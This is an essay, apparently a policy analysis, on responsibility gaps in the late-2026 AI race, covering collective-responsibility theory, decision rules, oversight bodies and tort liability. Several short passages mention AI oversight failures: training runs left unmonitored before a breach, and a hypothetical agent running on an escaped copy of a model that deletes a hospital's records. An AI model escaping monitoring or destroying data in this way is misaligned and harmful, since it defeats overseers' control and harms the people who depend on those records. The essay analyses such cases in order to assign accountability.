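Premise 4 is the weakest. If it were true, the developers would resemble the two friends, for whom every option was equally likely to fail. Braham and van Hees's account of the tragedy of the commons is a better comparison. Each herder on a shared pasture earns more by not limiting the herd, whatever the others do, and together they ruin the land. Their argument that the herders are responsible has three steps:

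1. Take a group of herders whose grazing is just enough to ruin the pasture. Each member's grazing is a cause under the NESS test.
2. Each of them could have held back enough not to be a cause.
3. It was reasonable to expect this. A herder need not let a family starve by keeping every cow at home, but could have sent fewer.

So every herder in such a group is responsible, even though holding back was never profitable. If everyone who uses the pasture belongs to at least one such group, they are all responsible. The same applies to people who pollute a river or the atmosphere, if they have a reasonable way to pollute less. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) also finds no responsibility gap in its own pollution example.

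Developers are more like polluters than like the friends. A company that tested for longer or monitored more closely would be less likely to cause a disaster, whatever its rivals did, whereas neither friend could improve the odds by choosing the station or the café. The friends also wanted the same thing and lacked only information, while each developer has something to gain from pressing ahead while its rivals hold back.

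Two developers who sincerely want to pause together could still end up like the friends if they adopt different danger tests, so that one stops and the other carries on. If they had no way to compare their plans and neither test was the obvious choice, we could not blame either for the failure. In practice, they can agree on a test in advance. Like the friends, they may have no good options left by the day of the crisis, but they will have had years to prepare.

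Premises 2 and 4 are also hard to believe together. If the developers could have organised, each could at least have proposed limits or let outsiders check its work. If that was too much to ask of any of them, it is unclear why we should blame them as a group. Björnsson's example of the racist adults shows that the two premises can both be true, but the company leaders' statements of September 2026 make it hard for developers to use the adults' excuse.

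Premise 6 may be true of a junior engineer who knew about only one part of a system. It is unlikely to be true of everyone, since executives can delay a release and board members can demand a review. The conclusion requires that no individual is to blame, so it fails if even one person culpably ignored a reasonable option. The argument could still succeed if every developer took reasonable precautions and tried in good faith to agree on limits, and the developers failed anyway. But then we might doubt that they were collectively to blame, and the disaster could be a tragedy that involves no responsibility gap.

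### Verdicts for the five senses of responsibility

Danaher notes that a European Commission report on autonomous vehicles used van de Poel's five senses of responsibility to identify five possible gaps. The AI race, as it stood at the start of December 2026, also requires a separate judgment about whether each gap exists.

| Sense | Is there a gap? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | No | Each developer can explain its own decisions and its response to its rivals |
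| Blameworthiness | Probably not, though one is possible | Most developers had safer options, but some harm may exceed anyone's fault |
| Liability | Not necessarily | A company can owe compensation without deserving blame |
| Obligation | Yes | Nobody has the duty to see to it that the overall pace is safe |
| Virtue | Only partly | Some staff and leaders have taken on the problem, but their companies are still racing |

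Although developers are accountable, they might refuse to explain themselves, or the public might have no way to make them. Either would be a failure to enforce a responsibility that already exists. Liability is similar, because we can say that a company ought to compensate its victims without knowing whether a court would order it to, or whether the company could afford the damages for a catastrophe.

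We need to separate blame for racing from blame for the full extent of the harm. We can blame a developer for rejecting a reasonable safety measure or refusing to discuss limits, but it does not follow that the developer is to blame for every death in a disaster that also depended on its rivals and on chance. Some of the remaining harm would be due to luck. The rest could be a gap in blame if each contributor reasonably relied on others to take precautions, but the developers' public warnings about one another so far make such reliance hard to believe.

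Virtue is harder to judge because it is a trait of character, and a group does not have it the way a person does. The employees' July statement and some leaders' invitations to outside evaluators are signs that people are willing to take responsibility. How far they are willing to go will be clearer when taking responsibility means that their companies lose a lead over competitors.

The gap in obligation is the clearest. Each developer has a duty to make its own models safe and to work towards common limits. But no company can see to it, in Goodin's sense, that the pace of the whole field is safe, because it does not control its rivals. The most we can ask of it is to try. If the duty to succeed belongs to anyone, it belongs only to the developers as a group. The planned standards body could take on part of this duty, but its founders have not described a role for it in setting the field's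 pace.

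## How decision rules and oversight create or close gaps

Nobody has the duty to keep the overall pace of AI development safe, largely because nobody has created a post or body with that job. Responsibility gaps often depend on institutional arrangements, including who may decide, in what order, and who checks the decision. Logicians have worked out which decision rules leave nobody responsible, and Thompson has proposed a way to appoint people who will be responsible in the future.

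### The strict test

Researchers who study decision rules often use a stricter test than Braham and van Hees's avoidance condition. Under this test, people are responsible for an outcome only if they could have taken an action that was certain to prevent it, whatever anyone else did. Being able to make the outcome less likely is not enough. If people act in turn, the test applies at each person's turn, with earlier choices taken as fixed.

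In *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, Junli Jiang and Pavel Naumov describe two factories on a river where the fish die only if both factories pollute. If both do, each is responsible, because either could have saved the fish by not polluting. But each can blame the other, which may create a "circle of blame".

The other example is a death row prisoner in one of the many US states where clemency requires the support of both a clemency board and the governor. Suppose both refuse, the state executes the prisoner, and a DNA test later shows that he was innocent. Neither the board nor the governor could have guaranteed his survival, because the other might still have refused, so on the strict test nobody is responsible for his death.

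In practice the board decides first, but this does not close the gap. If the board refuses, the governor cannot overrule it, and the board can say that the governor might have refused anyway. Someone is responsible only if the board supports the prisoner and the governor then refuses, because at that point only the governor can save him.

A race in which any one developer can cause a disaster has the same structure. Preventing the disaster takes restraint from every developer, just as saving the prisoner takes support from both the board and the governor. The table shows what happens if developer A chooses first and developer B sees A's choice, assuming that a disaster follows if either races.

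| A's choice | B's choice | Result | Responsible on the strict test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Races | Races | Disaster | Nobody |
| Races | Holds back | Disaster | Nobody |
| Holds back | Races | Disaster | B |
| Holds back | Holds back | No disaster | – |

A is never responsible, because B might have raced whatever A did. B is responsible only if A held back. With ten developers, only the last to choose could be responsible, and only if the other nine had held back. If they all chose at once, nobody would be responsible for any disaster. The factory case is like a race that ends in disaster only if every developer takes part, in which case all of them are responsible.

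Some responsibility gaps close when people act in turn instead of at the same time. Jiang and Naumov imagine a salsa team whose rules require a woman and a man to appear in costumes of the same colour. Ann, Bob and Charles forget to coordinate, turn up in red, white and blue, and lose their place in the competition. None of them could have guaranteed a match, so none is individually responsible. But if Bob and Charles choose first, Ann can always match one of them, so she alone is responsible if the team fails. Similarly, two developers who want to pause together could avoid a mismatch if one published its danger test before the other chose. In a race, though, the second developer may see the first's choice and still prefer to race.

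### The choice between gaps and fragments

Braham and van Hees use their looser avoidance condition and still find a limit on what rules can achieve. Their theorem in *Voids or Fragmentation* concerns three properties that we might want a decision rule to have:

- No dictator: nobody can force whichever outcome they like, regardless of what the others do.
- No voids: for every feature of every outcome, at least one person is responsible.
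- No fragmentation: everyone who is responsible for some feature of an outcome is responsible for the same features.

They prove that a decision rule without a dictator can rule out responsibility voids only if it sometimes fragments responsibility.

Their example of fragmentation is a committee hiring an economist. Ben and Alice work on social choice theory, while Charlie is an econometrician. One member votes for each candidate, and the chair breaks the tie in favour of Ben. The member who voted for Alice is partly responsible for the department hiring a social choice theorist, because a vote for Charlie would have made that less likely, but is not responsible for it hiring a man. The member who voted for Charlie is partly responsible for the department hiring a man, but not for it hiring a social choice theorist. Only the chair is responsible for every feature of the result.

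Fragmentation can also separate what people are responsible for from what they value. Braham and van Hees argue that people who voted for Ralph Nader in Florida in 2000 were responsible for George W. Bush's victory, although most of them were far from Bush politically, because a vote for Al Gore would have done more to prevent it. Something similar could happen on the board of an AI company. Suppose nine directors vote on whether to release, delay or cancel a model, and the option with the most votes wins. Four vote to release, three to delay and two to cancel. The two who voted to cancel could have stopped the release, five votes to four, by voting for delay. If they knew that delay had more support than cancellation, they would share responsibility for the release, even though they opposed it most strongly.

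Braham and van Hees would rather accept fragmentation than a dictator or a void. A dictator decides without the benefit of other people's knowledge and denies them the chance to accept responsibility, while a void may let culpable managers escape blame. But fragmentation makes blame harder to compare. After an AI disaster, an executive might be responsible for releasing the system early, an evaluator for missing a fault, and an official for failing to set a limit. An inquiry would have to judge how much each failure mattered, and all three people could dispute its judgment.

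The theorem is less restrictive in practice than it sounds. It shows that every rule without a dictator produces a void or fragmentation under some pattern of choices, and that pattern may be rare. It also covers every feature of an outcome, including trivial ones such as whether the person hired is bald. Braham and van Hees doubt that only trivial features cause the problem, but they leave open which features do.

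### Rules that give someone the final say

In *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) study rules for yes-or-no decisions in which everyone knows what has already happened. They prove that, on the strict test, such a rule leaves no gap if and only if, however the decision unfolds, there is a step at which one person can guarantee either answer. They call this an "elected dictatorship". The person with this power need not be the same each time and may choose not to use it.

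One example from the literature is a dean who can make an unpopular decision or pass it to a committee of three. No member of the committee can guarantee a result, because the other two can outvote them. But the dean could have guaranteed either outcome, so the dean is responsible for whatever the committee decides. A chief executive who could veto a release but leaves the decision to a panel of experts is in the same position.

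To launch an American Minuteman II missile, by contrast, the President had to give the order and two officers then had to turn keys 12 feet apart at the same moment. If the missile launched, all three would be responsible, because any of them could have prevented it. If the President gave the order but the missile did not launch, nobody would be responsible on the strict test, because no one person could have guaranteed a launch.

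The missile rule has a gap only when nothing happens. Naumov and Tao's theorem requires someone to be responsible whether the answer is yes or no. If we only want someone to be responsible for a disaster, it is enough that someone could have stopped the AI developers, even if that person could not make anyone build anything. If that person halted a project that would have led to a new medicine, there might be nobody responsible for the loss of the medicine, but most people would probably accept this to close the more dangerous gap.

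Having exactly one person to blame requires a different rule. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, consider a bill that fails because the US President vetoes it and Congress doesn't override the veto. Both are responsible, since either could have made the bill law. They prove that, when people act in turn and see one another's moves, only a rule that gives one person the final say can always avoid shared responsibility. With two people, one of them must be a dictator from the start. Avoiding shared responsibility is less urgent than avoiding a gap, because two officials who blame each other for a disaster can both be held to account.

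Jiang and Naumov note that many decision rules avoid both gaps and shared responsibility, but they prove that checking a rule for gaps is computationally very hard in general, even if everyone acts only once and in a fixed order. Designers of a large system therefore cannot count on testing rules until one passes. For a few developers and a regulator, we can still check by hand, as in the table above.

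### What the strict test leaves out

The strict test measures control over an outcome, not whether anyone did wrong. Naumov's uncle once braked at a yellow light, and a lorry hit his car from behind, injuring him. On the strict test, the uncle was responsible for the collision because he would have avoided it by driving on. The lorry driver was not responsible because braking would not have stopped the lorry in time. Yet it would be odd to blame the uncle for trying to obey the law, and we might want to know whether the lorry had been following too closely.

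The strict test also clears people who could have done a great deal of good, such as a developer that could have halved the risk of a catastrophe but not removed it. The avoidance condition would hold the developer responsible for the catastrophe if halving the risk was a reasonable option. It would also hold the clemency board responsible for refusing if supporting the prisoner was reasonable, because the refusal was enough to cause the execution and support would have given the prisoner a chance. The clemency case therefore shows a gap in control, but not necessarily in blame.

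Results about voting also depend on the test for responsibility. Duijf and Van De Putte (2021), in *The problem of no hands*, ask whether each voter did as much as possible to avoid the decision. They agree with Braham and van Hees that Pettit's committee leaves no gap if tactical voting is acceptable. The same is true of every rule of this kind in which, roughly, a given answer to a question always pushes the decision the same way. Some other rules do leave gaps. Their main results exclude rules that require unanimity on a question, so they do not settle the clemency case.

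Naumov and Tao argue that being responsible for an outcome also requires knowing which action would prevent it. Suppose Alice holds a long straw and a short one, and Bob has to pick without knowing which is which. One of his choices guarantees the long straw, but they argue that he should not count as responsible for drawing the short one because he does not know which choice that is. An official who may halt any training run but cannot tell which runs are dangerous is in a similar position. The official could halt every run to be safe, but it might be unreasonable to expect this. Giving someone the final say is therefore of little use unless they also have the information to use it well.

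### Design responsibility

Drawing on the study of real organisations, Thompson similarly suggests that once an inquiry has blamed individuals as far as it fairly can, it should ask who was responsible for the organisation's design. People who knew about a defective structure and had the power to change it may be responsible for the harm that followed, even if the harm was very large.

Looking only at past designers would bring the problem of many hands back. Many people shape an organisation over the years, and some have left by the time it fails. Others knew about the defect but had no power to fix it, or had the power and did not know. Thompson therefore proposes "prospective design responsibility", which works as follows:

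1. Investigators find out which individuals made mistakes and which faults lay in the structure.
2. The organisation, or the government, appoints particular people to monitor the structure and to change it or recommend changes.
3. If the structure fails again and the overseers have neglected this task, we know whom to blame, however many people contributed to the harm itself.

Overseers need enough independence to avoid acting under undue pressure and enough knowledge to avoid acting in ignorance, which are the two parts of Thompson's volitional criterion. These requirements can conflict, because overseers often learn most from friends inside the organisation, whom they may then find harder to criticise.

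#### The 9/11 Commission

After the attacks of September 2001, Congress appointed a commission of ten members from both parties. The commission interviewed hundreds of people but decided not to blame individuals. One of its co-chairs later explained that a list of "bad actors" would have split the commission. In their 567-page report, the members instead emphasised a "failure of imagination" and wrote that "information was not shared", without naming the people who should have shared it.

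Thompson objects that nobody can redesign a role without knowing what its holder did and could have done. For example, the counterterrorism adviser Richard Clarke had less access to the President under George W. Bush than under Bill Clinton. The remedy might be to appoint better senior officials if they neglected Clarke's warnings, but it would be to strengthen his post if it had become too weak for its holder to be heard. Thompson insists that investigators know who made which decisions, but not that a report publish names.

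The commission was more specific about roles in its recommendations than in its diagnosis. It proposed a director of national intelligence to coordinate the agencies, and Congress created the post. But according to Thompson, the director never received the power over budgets and staff that the job required.

#### The Gulf oil spill

In April 2010, an explosion on a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers and released nearly five million barrels of oil. President Obama's seven-member commission, made up mostly of independent experts, came closer to Thompson's ideal. It found that the companies involved had caused the blowout through a series of mistakes, many of which had saved them time and money. Their plan for responding to a spill included measures to protect walruses, which do not live in the Gulf.

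Several government agencies oversaw drilling, but none had overall authority. The main one had the conflicting tasks of promoting drilling and making sure it was safe. Some of its senior officials were corrupt, but Thompson thinks promotion would probably have overshadowed safety even if they had been honest. The government later split the agency into three.

Splitting the agency left a subtler problem, which is that people who know enough to regulate drilling tend to share the industry's outlook. Thompson therefore favours adding a council of citizens who would give more weight to people whom a spill might harm. Alaska gained one after the Exxon Valdez disaster, but Congress did not pass a bill to require them elsewhere. Thompson admits that a council adds more people to a problem of many hands, but its members have only one task and no interest that conflicts with it.

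#### The credit rating agencies

Before the financial crisis of 2007, rating agencies such as Moody's gave their highest grade to securities that turned out to be nearly worthless. Banks chose and paid the agencies, so an agency that gave honest but unwelcome ratings could lose its clients. Moody's earned nearly half of its revenue from rating such securities in the year before the collapse. In 2006, Congress gave the Securities and Exchange Commission more power over the agencies but barred it from examining the substance of their ratings.

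The US Senate later approved an amendment that would have had an independent board assign a rating agency to each new security. The bank would still have paid for the rating, but it could no longer have shopped around for a favourable one. Congress dropped the proposal from the final law. Thompson likes the proposal because the board would have judged the agencies' performance without re-rating the securities itself.

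### Who could stop every developer

By the autumn of 2026, leading AI executives and researchers were urging governments, rivals and outside institutions to restrain the industry, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei had already argued in June that the US government should be able to block dangerous AI. He also worried that lawmakers move much more slowly than the technology. Even an official with the final say could not prevent a disaster if lawmakers granted that authority too late.

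It is not yet clear what such an official would control. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) defines pacing as moderating when AI systems above a given level of capability are developed in a particular jurisdiction. An overseer would therefore need a way to measure capability, a limit, and the means to enforce it. In November, Leicht still thought that nobody knew what pacing would mean in practice, and warned that policymakers might rush into a flawed version if nobody developed a better one first (*Putting Pacing Into Practice*, 2026). The coordinated pausing schemes that developers could set up themselves would also need a capability measure, a limit, and a means of enforcement.

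Congress could give an official power over every American developer. But a new law normally needs the support of the House, the Senate and the President, so the situation resembles the clemency case with three parties instead of two. If the House rejects a bill, its leaders can say that the Senate might have rejected it anyway. Under the strict test, perhaps nobody is responsible for the lack of an overseer. Under the avoidance condition, legislators who blocked a workable bill without good reason could still be responsible for making an overseer less likely.

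The nearest thing to a named overseer is the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that President Trump announced on 4 October. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. The 9/11 Commission proposed the post Clayton holds. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force began work in mid-October with a 120-day deadline and told AI companies to report incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

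Naming particular officials follows Thompson's advice. Incident reports would also give those officials some of the knowledge overseers need, particularly about faults that several companies share. But telling companies to take responsibility for their own incidents does not make anyone responsible for how fast they all move. If Clayton receives ten alarming reports but has no power to halt training, the task force will know about the danger without being able to prevent it. Thompson's complaint about the intelligence director's original powers would then apply to that office again.

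### Who reviews the companies' safety policies

Outside legal requirements, companies still do much of the reviewing themselves. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust have a say in some of its riskiest decisions, and the White House accord of September relies on company boards for independent oversight. Boards can obtain detailed information, but directors also have reasons to care about revenue. Boards resemble the internal barriers some rating agencies put between analysts and sales staff, which Thompson considers useful but insufficient.

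Outside evaluators can be more independent, depending on who chooses them. If a developer picks its own evaluators and can replace them, the evaluators may have the same reason as a rating agency to avoid unwelcome findings. The standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning would certify auditors, which could keep out incompetent ones. Certification would not remove the conflict of interest if each company could still choose the most lenient certified auditor. A board that the developers did not control could assign an auditor to each company and require the company to pay the auditor regardless of the findings.

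Evaluators also need access to the substance of a company's work. A reviewer allowed to check only whether a company has followed its own policy is in much the same position as the Securities and Exchange Commission under the 2006 law. The evaluators Anthropic has begun to embed have access similar to an employee's and should be able to learn far more. But people who spend months working alongside a company's researchers may come to share their outlook. The board that assigns evaluators could move them between companies, though some knowledge would be lost each time.

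Independent groups can also investigate after an accident. Two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, published a post-mortem of the attack on Hugging Face, which Martin recommends as a full account. Thompson's distinction between individuals and structures applies to the training runs that OpenAI left unmonitored before the breach. If a manager had rejected a proposal to monitor them, the manager's judgement would be at fault. If nobody had the job of looking for unmonitored runs, OpenAI would need to create that role. Extending the monitoring fixes the known weakness in either case, but only the new role would help the company find other weaknesses.

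### Governments that promote and police AI

The US government has strategic and economic reasons to want faster AI development. Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* describes Trump's argument that tighter safety rules could give China an advantage. Martin cites a projection that investment in AI could make up as much as 2.5% of US economic output in 2027, and notes that AI stocks fell after company leaders called for a slowdown.

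The task force's membership reflects these competing aims. It includes Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). A treasury secretary has good reason to worry about a fall in investment, and an intelligence director about losing a lead over China. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law, could help developers find a lawful way to coordinate but might also have to challenge an agreement between them. Safety could come second, as it did at the agency that regulated drilling, even if none of these officials is corrupt.

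Thompson's lesson is that the people who judge safety should have no duty to promote the industry. Someone still has to decide how much speed to give up for safety. But if a safety agency recommended a halt and the President overruled it to keep ahead of China, everyone could see who had made the choice. When one group weighs both aims in private, it is harder to tell whether its members thought a project was safe or thought the risk was worth taking.

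### How much power an overseer needs

An official who could halt every developer would have a great deal of power, and might use it to favour one company or hold back a useful technology for political reasons. But the power to stop a project is much more limited than control over what companies build, and several people can share it. How they share it affects both safety and responsibility.

Suppose an overseer would halt 80% of dangerous projects and mistakenly halt 10% of safe ones (these numbers are invented). The table compares one such overseer with two who judge independently.

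| Rule | Dangerous projects halted | Safe projects halted | Responsible on the strict test if a dangerous project goes ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| One overseer decides | 80% | 10% | The overseer |
| Either of two can halt a project | 96% | 19% | Both |
| Both must agree to halt, deciding at once | 64% | 1% | Neither |

Requiring both overseers to agree protects companies from mistaken halts, but it misses more dangers and brings back the clemency problem. Letting either of them act catches more dangers and leaves no gap in control, but it causes nearly twice as many mistaken halts as having one overseer. That may be acceptable for preventing a catastrophe that nobody could undo, but probably not for preventing an ordinary software fault. A right of appeal could reduce the harm from mistaken halts, but the appeals body would then share responsibility for any dangerous project it allowed to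 continue.

The benefit of a second overseer depends on how independent it is of the first. If both came from the same laboratory and used the same tests, they would tend to miss the same dangers, and the second might add little. This is another argument for Thompson's citizens' council, whose members could not replace the experts but are less likely to overlook the same things.

### Overseers who depend on the industry

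The industry might gain influence over its overseers, a problem often called regulatory capture. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) notes that critics raised this concern about the employees' statement in July. Large developers might welcome rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Trump announced the task force about a week after meeting the leaders of the largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The meeting is weak evidence of capture, since any competent regulator has to talk to the companies it regulates.

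The task force also plans to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and the operators of critical infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). This could bring in some of the perspectives Thompson wanted from a citizens' council. But officials can ignore people they only consult. They would find it harder to ignore a council with its own staff, access to incident reports and the right to publish its advice.

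### Developers in other countries

No American official can halt a developer in China. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* reports that the Chinese response to proposals for pacing was to call them a "Cold War tactic". If companies in both countries could each cause a catastrophe alone, the two governments would be in the same position as the board and the governor, because neither could guarantee prevention by stopping only its own companies.

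National oversight can still be useful. Lifland and colleagues argue that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which train their own models on the outputs of American models and would have less advanced technology to steal. The size of this effect is uncertain, especially if Chinese developers came to rely more on their own research. But if a government could reduce the risk without excessive sacrifice and chose not to, the fact that some risk would have remained would not excuse it.

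### Systems that act with little supervision

*The Accountability Horizon* raises a doubt about whether better oversight would help once AI systems act largely by themselves. It models groups in which people and AI systems influence one another's decisions, and sets out four conditions for assigning responsibility:

- Only those who contributed to an outcome can be responsible for it.
- Nobody's responsibility can exceed what they were able to foresee.
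- At least one party must have more than trivial responsibility for each type of outcome.
- The shares of responsibility must account for the whole outcome.

The paper proves that, within its model, no scheme for assigning responsibility to individual parties can meet all four conditions once the AI systems' autonomy passes a threshold. More audits or transparency would not help unless the systems also became less autonomous.

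The requirement that the shares of responsibility account for the whole outcome is disputable, because it treats responsibility as something to divide up, which Zimmerman rejects. Thompson's overseers would be responsible for how well they monitored an organisation, even if they had not foreseen everything its AI systems did. They could also limit how much autonomy developers give those systems. The proof therefore gives a reason to appoint overseers before the systems become highly autonomous.

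### Who oversees the overseers

If AI developers need an overseer because they cannot be trusted to watch themselves, the overseer may need one too, and so on without end. Thompson thinks this regress is most troublesome when each new body repeats the work of the one below it. The board that would have assigned rating agencies would have avoided this repetition because it had a different task. Bodies of equal rank can also check one another if rules require them to meet regularly and specify which has priority when they disagree. A safety agency, a citizens' council and a board that assigns auditors could divide oversight this way, without a fourth body above them.

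It is harder to say who should create these bodies. Company leaders can propose them, legislators can vote for them and the President can support them, but none of these people can set up the whole system alone. Until someone accepts the task, responsibility for designing the system has its own problem of many hands. Thompson's approach can still narrow down who is responsible, because some people have far more knowledge and power than others. Clayton and the other members of the task force have accepted a public role in dealing with the dangers of AI. If their 120 days run out in February 2027 and they have not proposed who should oversee the pace of development, they should be among the first who have to explain why.

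## Liability and legal duties when many contribute

If an AI disaster happened before anyone had taken charge of the pace of development, courts would still have to decide who should pay the victims, mostly under tort law, which lets people sue for injuries that others wrongfully cause. Judges have often dealt with harms with several contributors, and some of their solutions might apply to AI developers.

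Tort law addresses the problem of many hands within a single company by generally making employers pay for harm that their employees negligently cause at work. A victim can therefore sue the company without finding out which engineer made the mistake. Because rival companies do not employ one another, a victim who wants several developers to pay for the same disaster needs another legal argument.

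### Joint and several liability

When several wrongdoers are liable for the same harm and nobody can divide it among them, a court may hold them jointly and severally liable. Each then owes the victim the full amount, although the victim can collect it only once. A wrongdoer who pays more than their share can ask the others to contribute.

Suppose companies A, B and C are liable for a $90 million accident, and a court assigns 60% of the fault to A, 30% to B and 10% to C. A is bankrupt. If each company owed only its own share, the victims would receive $27 million from B and $9 million from C, and would lose the other $54 million. Under joint and several liability, they can collect the full $90 million from B and C together, or from C alone. This rule makes the other wrongdoers, rather than the victims, bear the loss from A's bankruptcy. Many US states have restricted it, partly because it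 can seem unfair to a defendant like C.

Joint and several liability determines who pays only after a court has found each company liable. If company B's model causes a disaster, company A can still argue that its own hurried testing injured nobody. *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (Tsalidis, 2026), a model bill from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, would let state courts impose joint and several liability across the "AI value chain". This would not change A's position, because a value chain normally runs from a developer to the businesses that build on its models, and A would not be part of B's.

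### Street racing and concerted action

Courts have sometimes held a driver liable for a crash in which only another driver's car hit anyone. In the Delaware Supreme Court case *Bierczynski v. Rogers* (1968), two teenagers, Ronald Bierczynski and Robert Race, drove down a hill almost side by side at more than twice the speed limit of 25 miles per hour. Race lost control and skidded into Cecil Rogers's car, which was stopped in the opposite lane. Bierczynski stayed in his own lane and stopped about 35 feet short of the collision, but the court still held him liable.

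The jury found both drivers negligent and held both liable, and the judges upheld the verdict. They reasoned that people who race on a highway act in concert, and each is liable for the harm another causes because he has "induced and encouraged the tort". The drivers denied that they had been racing, but the judges thought it was enough, whatever the conduct was called, if Bierczynski had deliberately kept up his speed to stop the other driver, Race, from passing.

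An AI developer that speeds up to stay ahead of a rival seems to be doing much the same thing as a street racer. The lack of a law against AI races would not be a complete defence. Delaware had no statute against street racing either, but the judges called it negligent because a reasonably prudent person would not do it. However, there was a speed limit, and Bierczynski admitted to breaking it. A court would find it harder to decide how fast a prudent AI developer should go, especially since companies in most markets are expected to compete to be first.

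The California Supreme Court's *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) shows how difficult it would be to extend the street-racing rule to an industry. Judith Sindell attributed her malignant tumour to DES, a synthetic hormone her mother had taken during pregnancy to prevent a miscarriage. She argued that the manufacturers had acted in concert by relying on one another's inadequate tests and copying one another's marketing. The majority rejected this argument because companies commonly imitate their competitors, and treating imitation as concerted action would make almost any manufacturer liable for its whole industry's defective products.

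A tacit understanding is enough to establish concerted action, even without an explicit agreement. A person can also be liable for knowingly giving substantial help or encouragement to someone else's wrongdoing. But the majority found no claim that the drug companies had encouraged one another to test too little, and doubted that a tacit understanding to leave something undone would count as concerted action. The majority distinguished the racing cases, which involved a few people, a single victim and usually a short span of time.

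Developers who shorten their tests because their rivals have done so look more like the drug companies than like Bierczynski. An article in Lawfare suggests that one AI company's irresponsible practices might have a "contagion effect", weakening its rivals' incentives to be careful. Victims would have to prove more than this general tendency, perhaps with messages showing that one developer knew another was skipping an essential test and encouraged it to do so. The rule may fit investors and suppliers better, if they provide money or chips for a project they know is negligent.

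Even in a road accident, alleging a race is not enough to establish liability. In the Delaware Supreme Court case *Wyatt v. Clendaniel*, the injured person relied on the Bierczynski rule, but the jury did not believe that the defendant's negligence had caused the accident, and there was little independent evidence of how the vehicles collided.

### Two hunters and one injured eye

In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), the California Supreme Court considered a case in which nobody knew which of two people had caused an injury. Charles Summers was hunting quail with two companions. When a bird flew up between them, both companions fired in his direction from 75 yards away, although they could see him. One pellet hit his eye and another his lip. Most of the damages were for the eye injury, and the pellet that caused it must have come from just one of the two guns.

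Normally, an injured person must prove that the defendant caused the injury. Summers could not prove this against either hunter, so both might have escaped liability. The judges therefore shifted the burden of proof, leaving each hunter "to absolve himself if he can". Neither could, so each was liable for the whole damage. The hunters could decide between themselves how to divide the cost.

This reasoning resembles Thompson's reply to the excuse from alternative cause, since in both cases each person blames the other, which would leave nobody responsible for the harm. But the hunters' excuse relied on missing evidence. Only one of them fired the pellet that hit Summers's eye, so only one could pass the NESS test for that injury. The judges held both liable because both had been negligent towards him.

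Suppose, similarly, that an AI agent deletes a hospital's records, and investigators establish that it ran on an escaped copy of either company A's model or company B's. Both companies had negligently left their models unmonitored that week. It would be reasonable to ask each company to prove that its model did not delete the records, and this could also encourage developers to keep good logs. But if B's model is known to have deleted them, *Summers* would not support a claim against A on the ground that its haste made B careless.

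### Paying by market share

Sindell could not use the hunters' rule as it stood. About 200 companies had made DES and only five were parties to the appeal, so the company that made the pills her mother took might not have been in court. Her illness had taken years to appear, and by then neither she nor the companies could identify which company that was.

The majority created a new rule, now called market-share liability, which works as follows:

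1. The injured person sues companies that together sold a substantial share of the product her mother might have taken.
2. Each company may escape by proving that it could not have made the pills in question. One had already done so by showing that it began making DES only after the plaintiff's birth.
3. Each of the others pays a part of the damages equal to its share of the market.

Suppose a company sold 30% of the DES and a thousand women each have a valid claim for $1 million. The company probably injured about 300 of them, so it should pay about $300 million. If it pays every woman $300,000, it pays the same total. The three dissenting judges objected that a company might have to pay a woman it had probably not injured. The majority answered that, across all the cases, each company would pay for roughly the harm its own pills had done.

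That answer depends on there being many similar injuries from interchangeable products. DES manufacturers all used the same formula, whereas AI models differ in their abilities and safeguards. A company with 30% of chatbot sales might be running 5% of the dangerous research, or 60% of it. And in a single catastrophe, there would be no other cases to even out the result. Market-share liability might better fit thousands of small frauds committed with similar AI-written messages, if nobody could tell which company's model had written which message. The victims would still have to show that making such a model available was wrong.

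### When a small industry controls a risk together

A federal court considered another approach in *Hall v. Du Pont* (1972), which the California Supreme Court discussed in *Sindell*. Blasting caps, small devices that set off explosives, had injured 13 children in 12 accidents. The six defendants made up almost the whole American industry. They had followed a common practice of not putting a warning on each cap, and had in effect left some of their safety work to their trade association. The federal court reasoned that the companies could therefore have jointly controlled the risk. If the children could show that one of the six had probably made the caps, each company would have to prove that it was not responsible.

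The rule was meant for industries of perhaps five or ten companies. The majority in *Sindell* declined to apply it to 200 drug makers that had not handed safety work to a trade association. The majority also thought the rule would be unfair where government regulators had largely set the industry's standards.

Frontier AI is closer to the blasting-cap industry, because it has few developers and several belong to the Frontier Model Forum. If the standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning approved a weak test and all its members adopted it, victims could argue that the companies had jointly controlled the danger. But the rule could discourage companies from cooperating on safety, because a shared standard would give victims evidence against all of them. Even with a shared standard, *Hall* would be of limited use. The victims in that case still had to connect their injuries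 to a product made by one of the defendants, and the common practice concerned the safety of those products, not how fast the companies brought out new ones.

### The nuclear insurance pool

Lawmakers can also decide in advance that an industry will pay together, without asking whether its members acted together. Congress did this for nuclear power in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes two layers of cover for large reactors:

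- Each nuclear plant site carries $500 million of private liability insurance.
- If an accident costs the public more than that, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor.

For a $5 billion accident, the site's insurance would pay the first $500 million. The owners of 95 reactors would split the other $4.5 billion, or about $47 million per reactor. No owner has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in any year, so they could take two years to pay. For the largest accident the scheme covers, payments could take more than six years.

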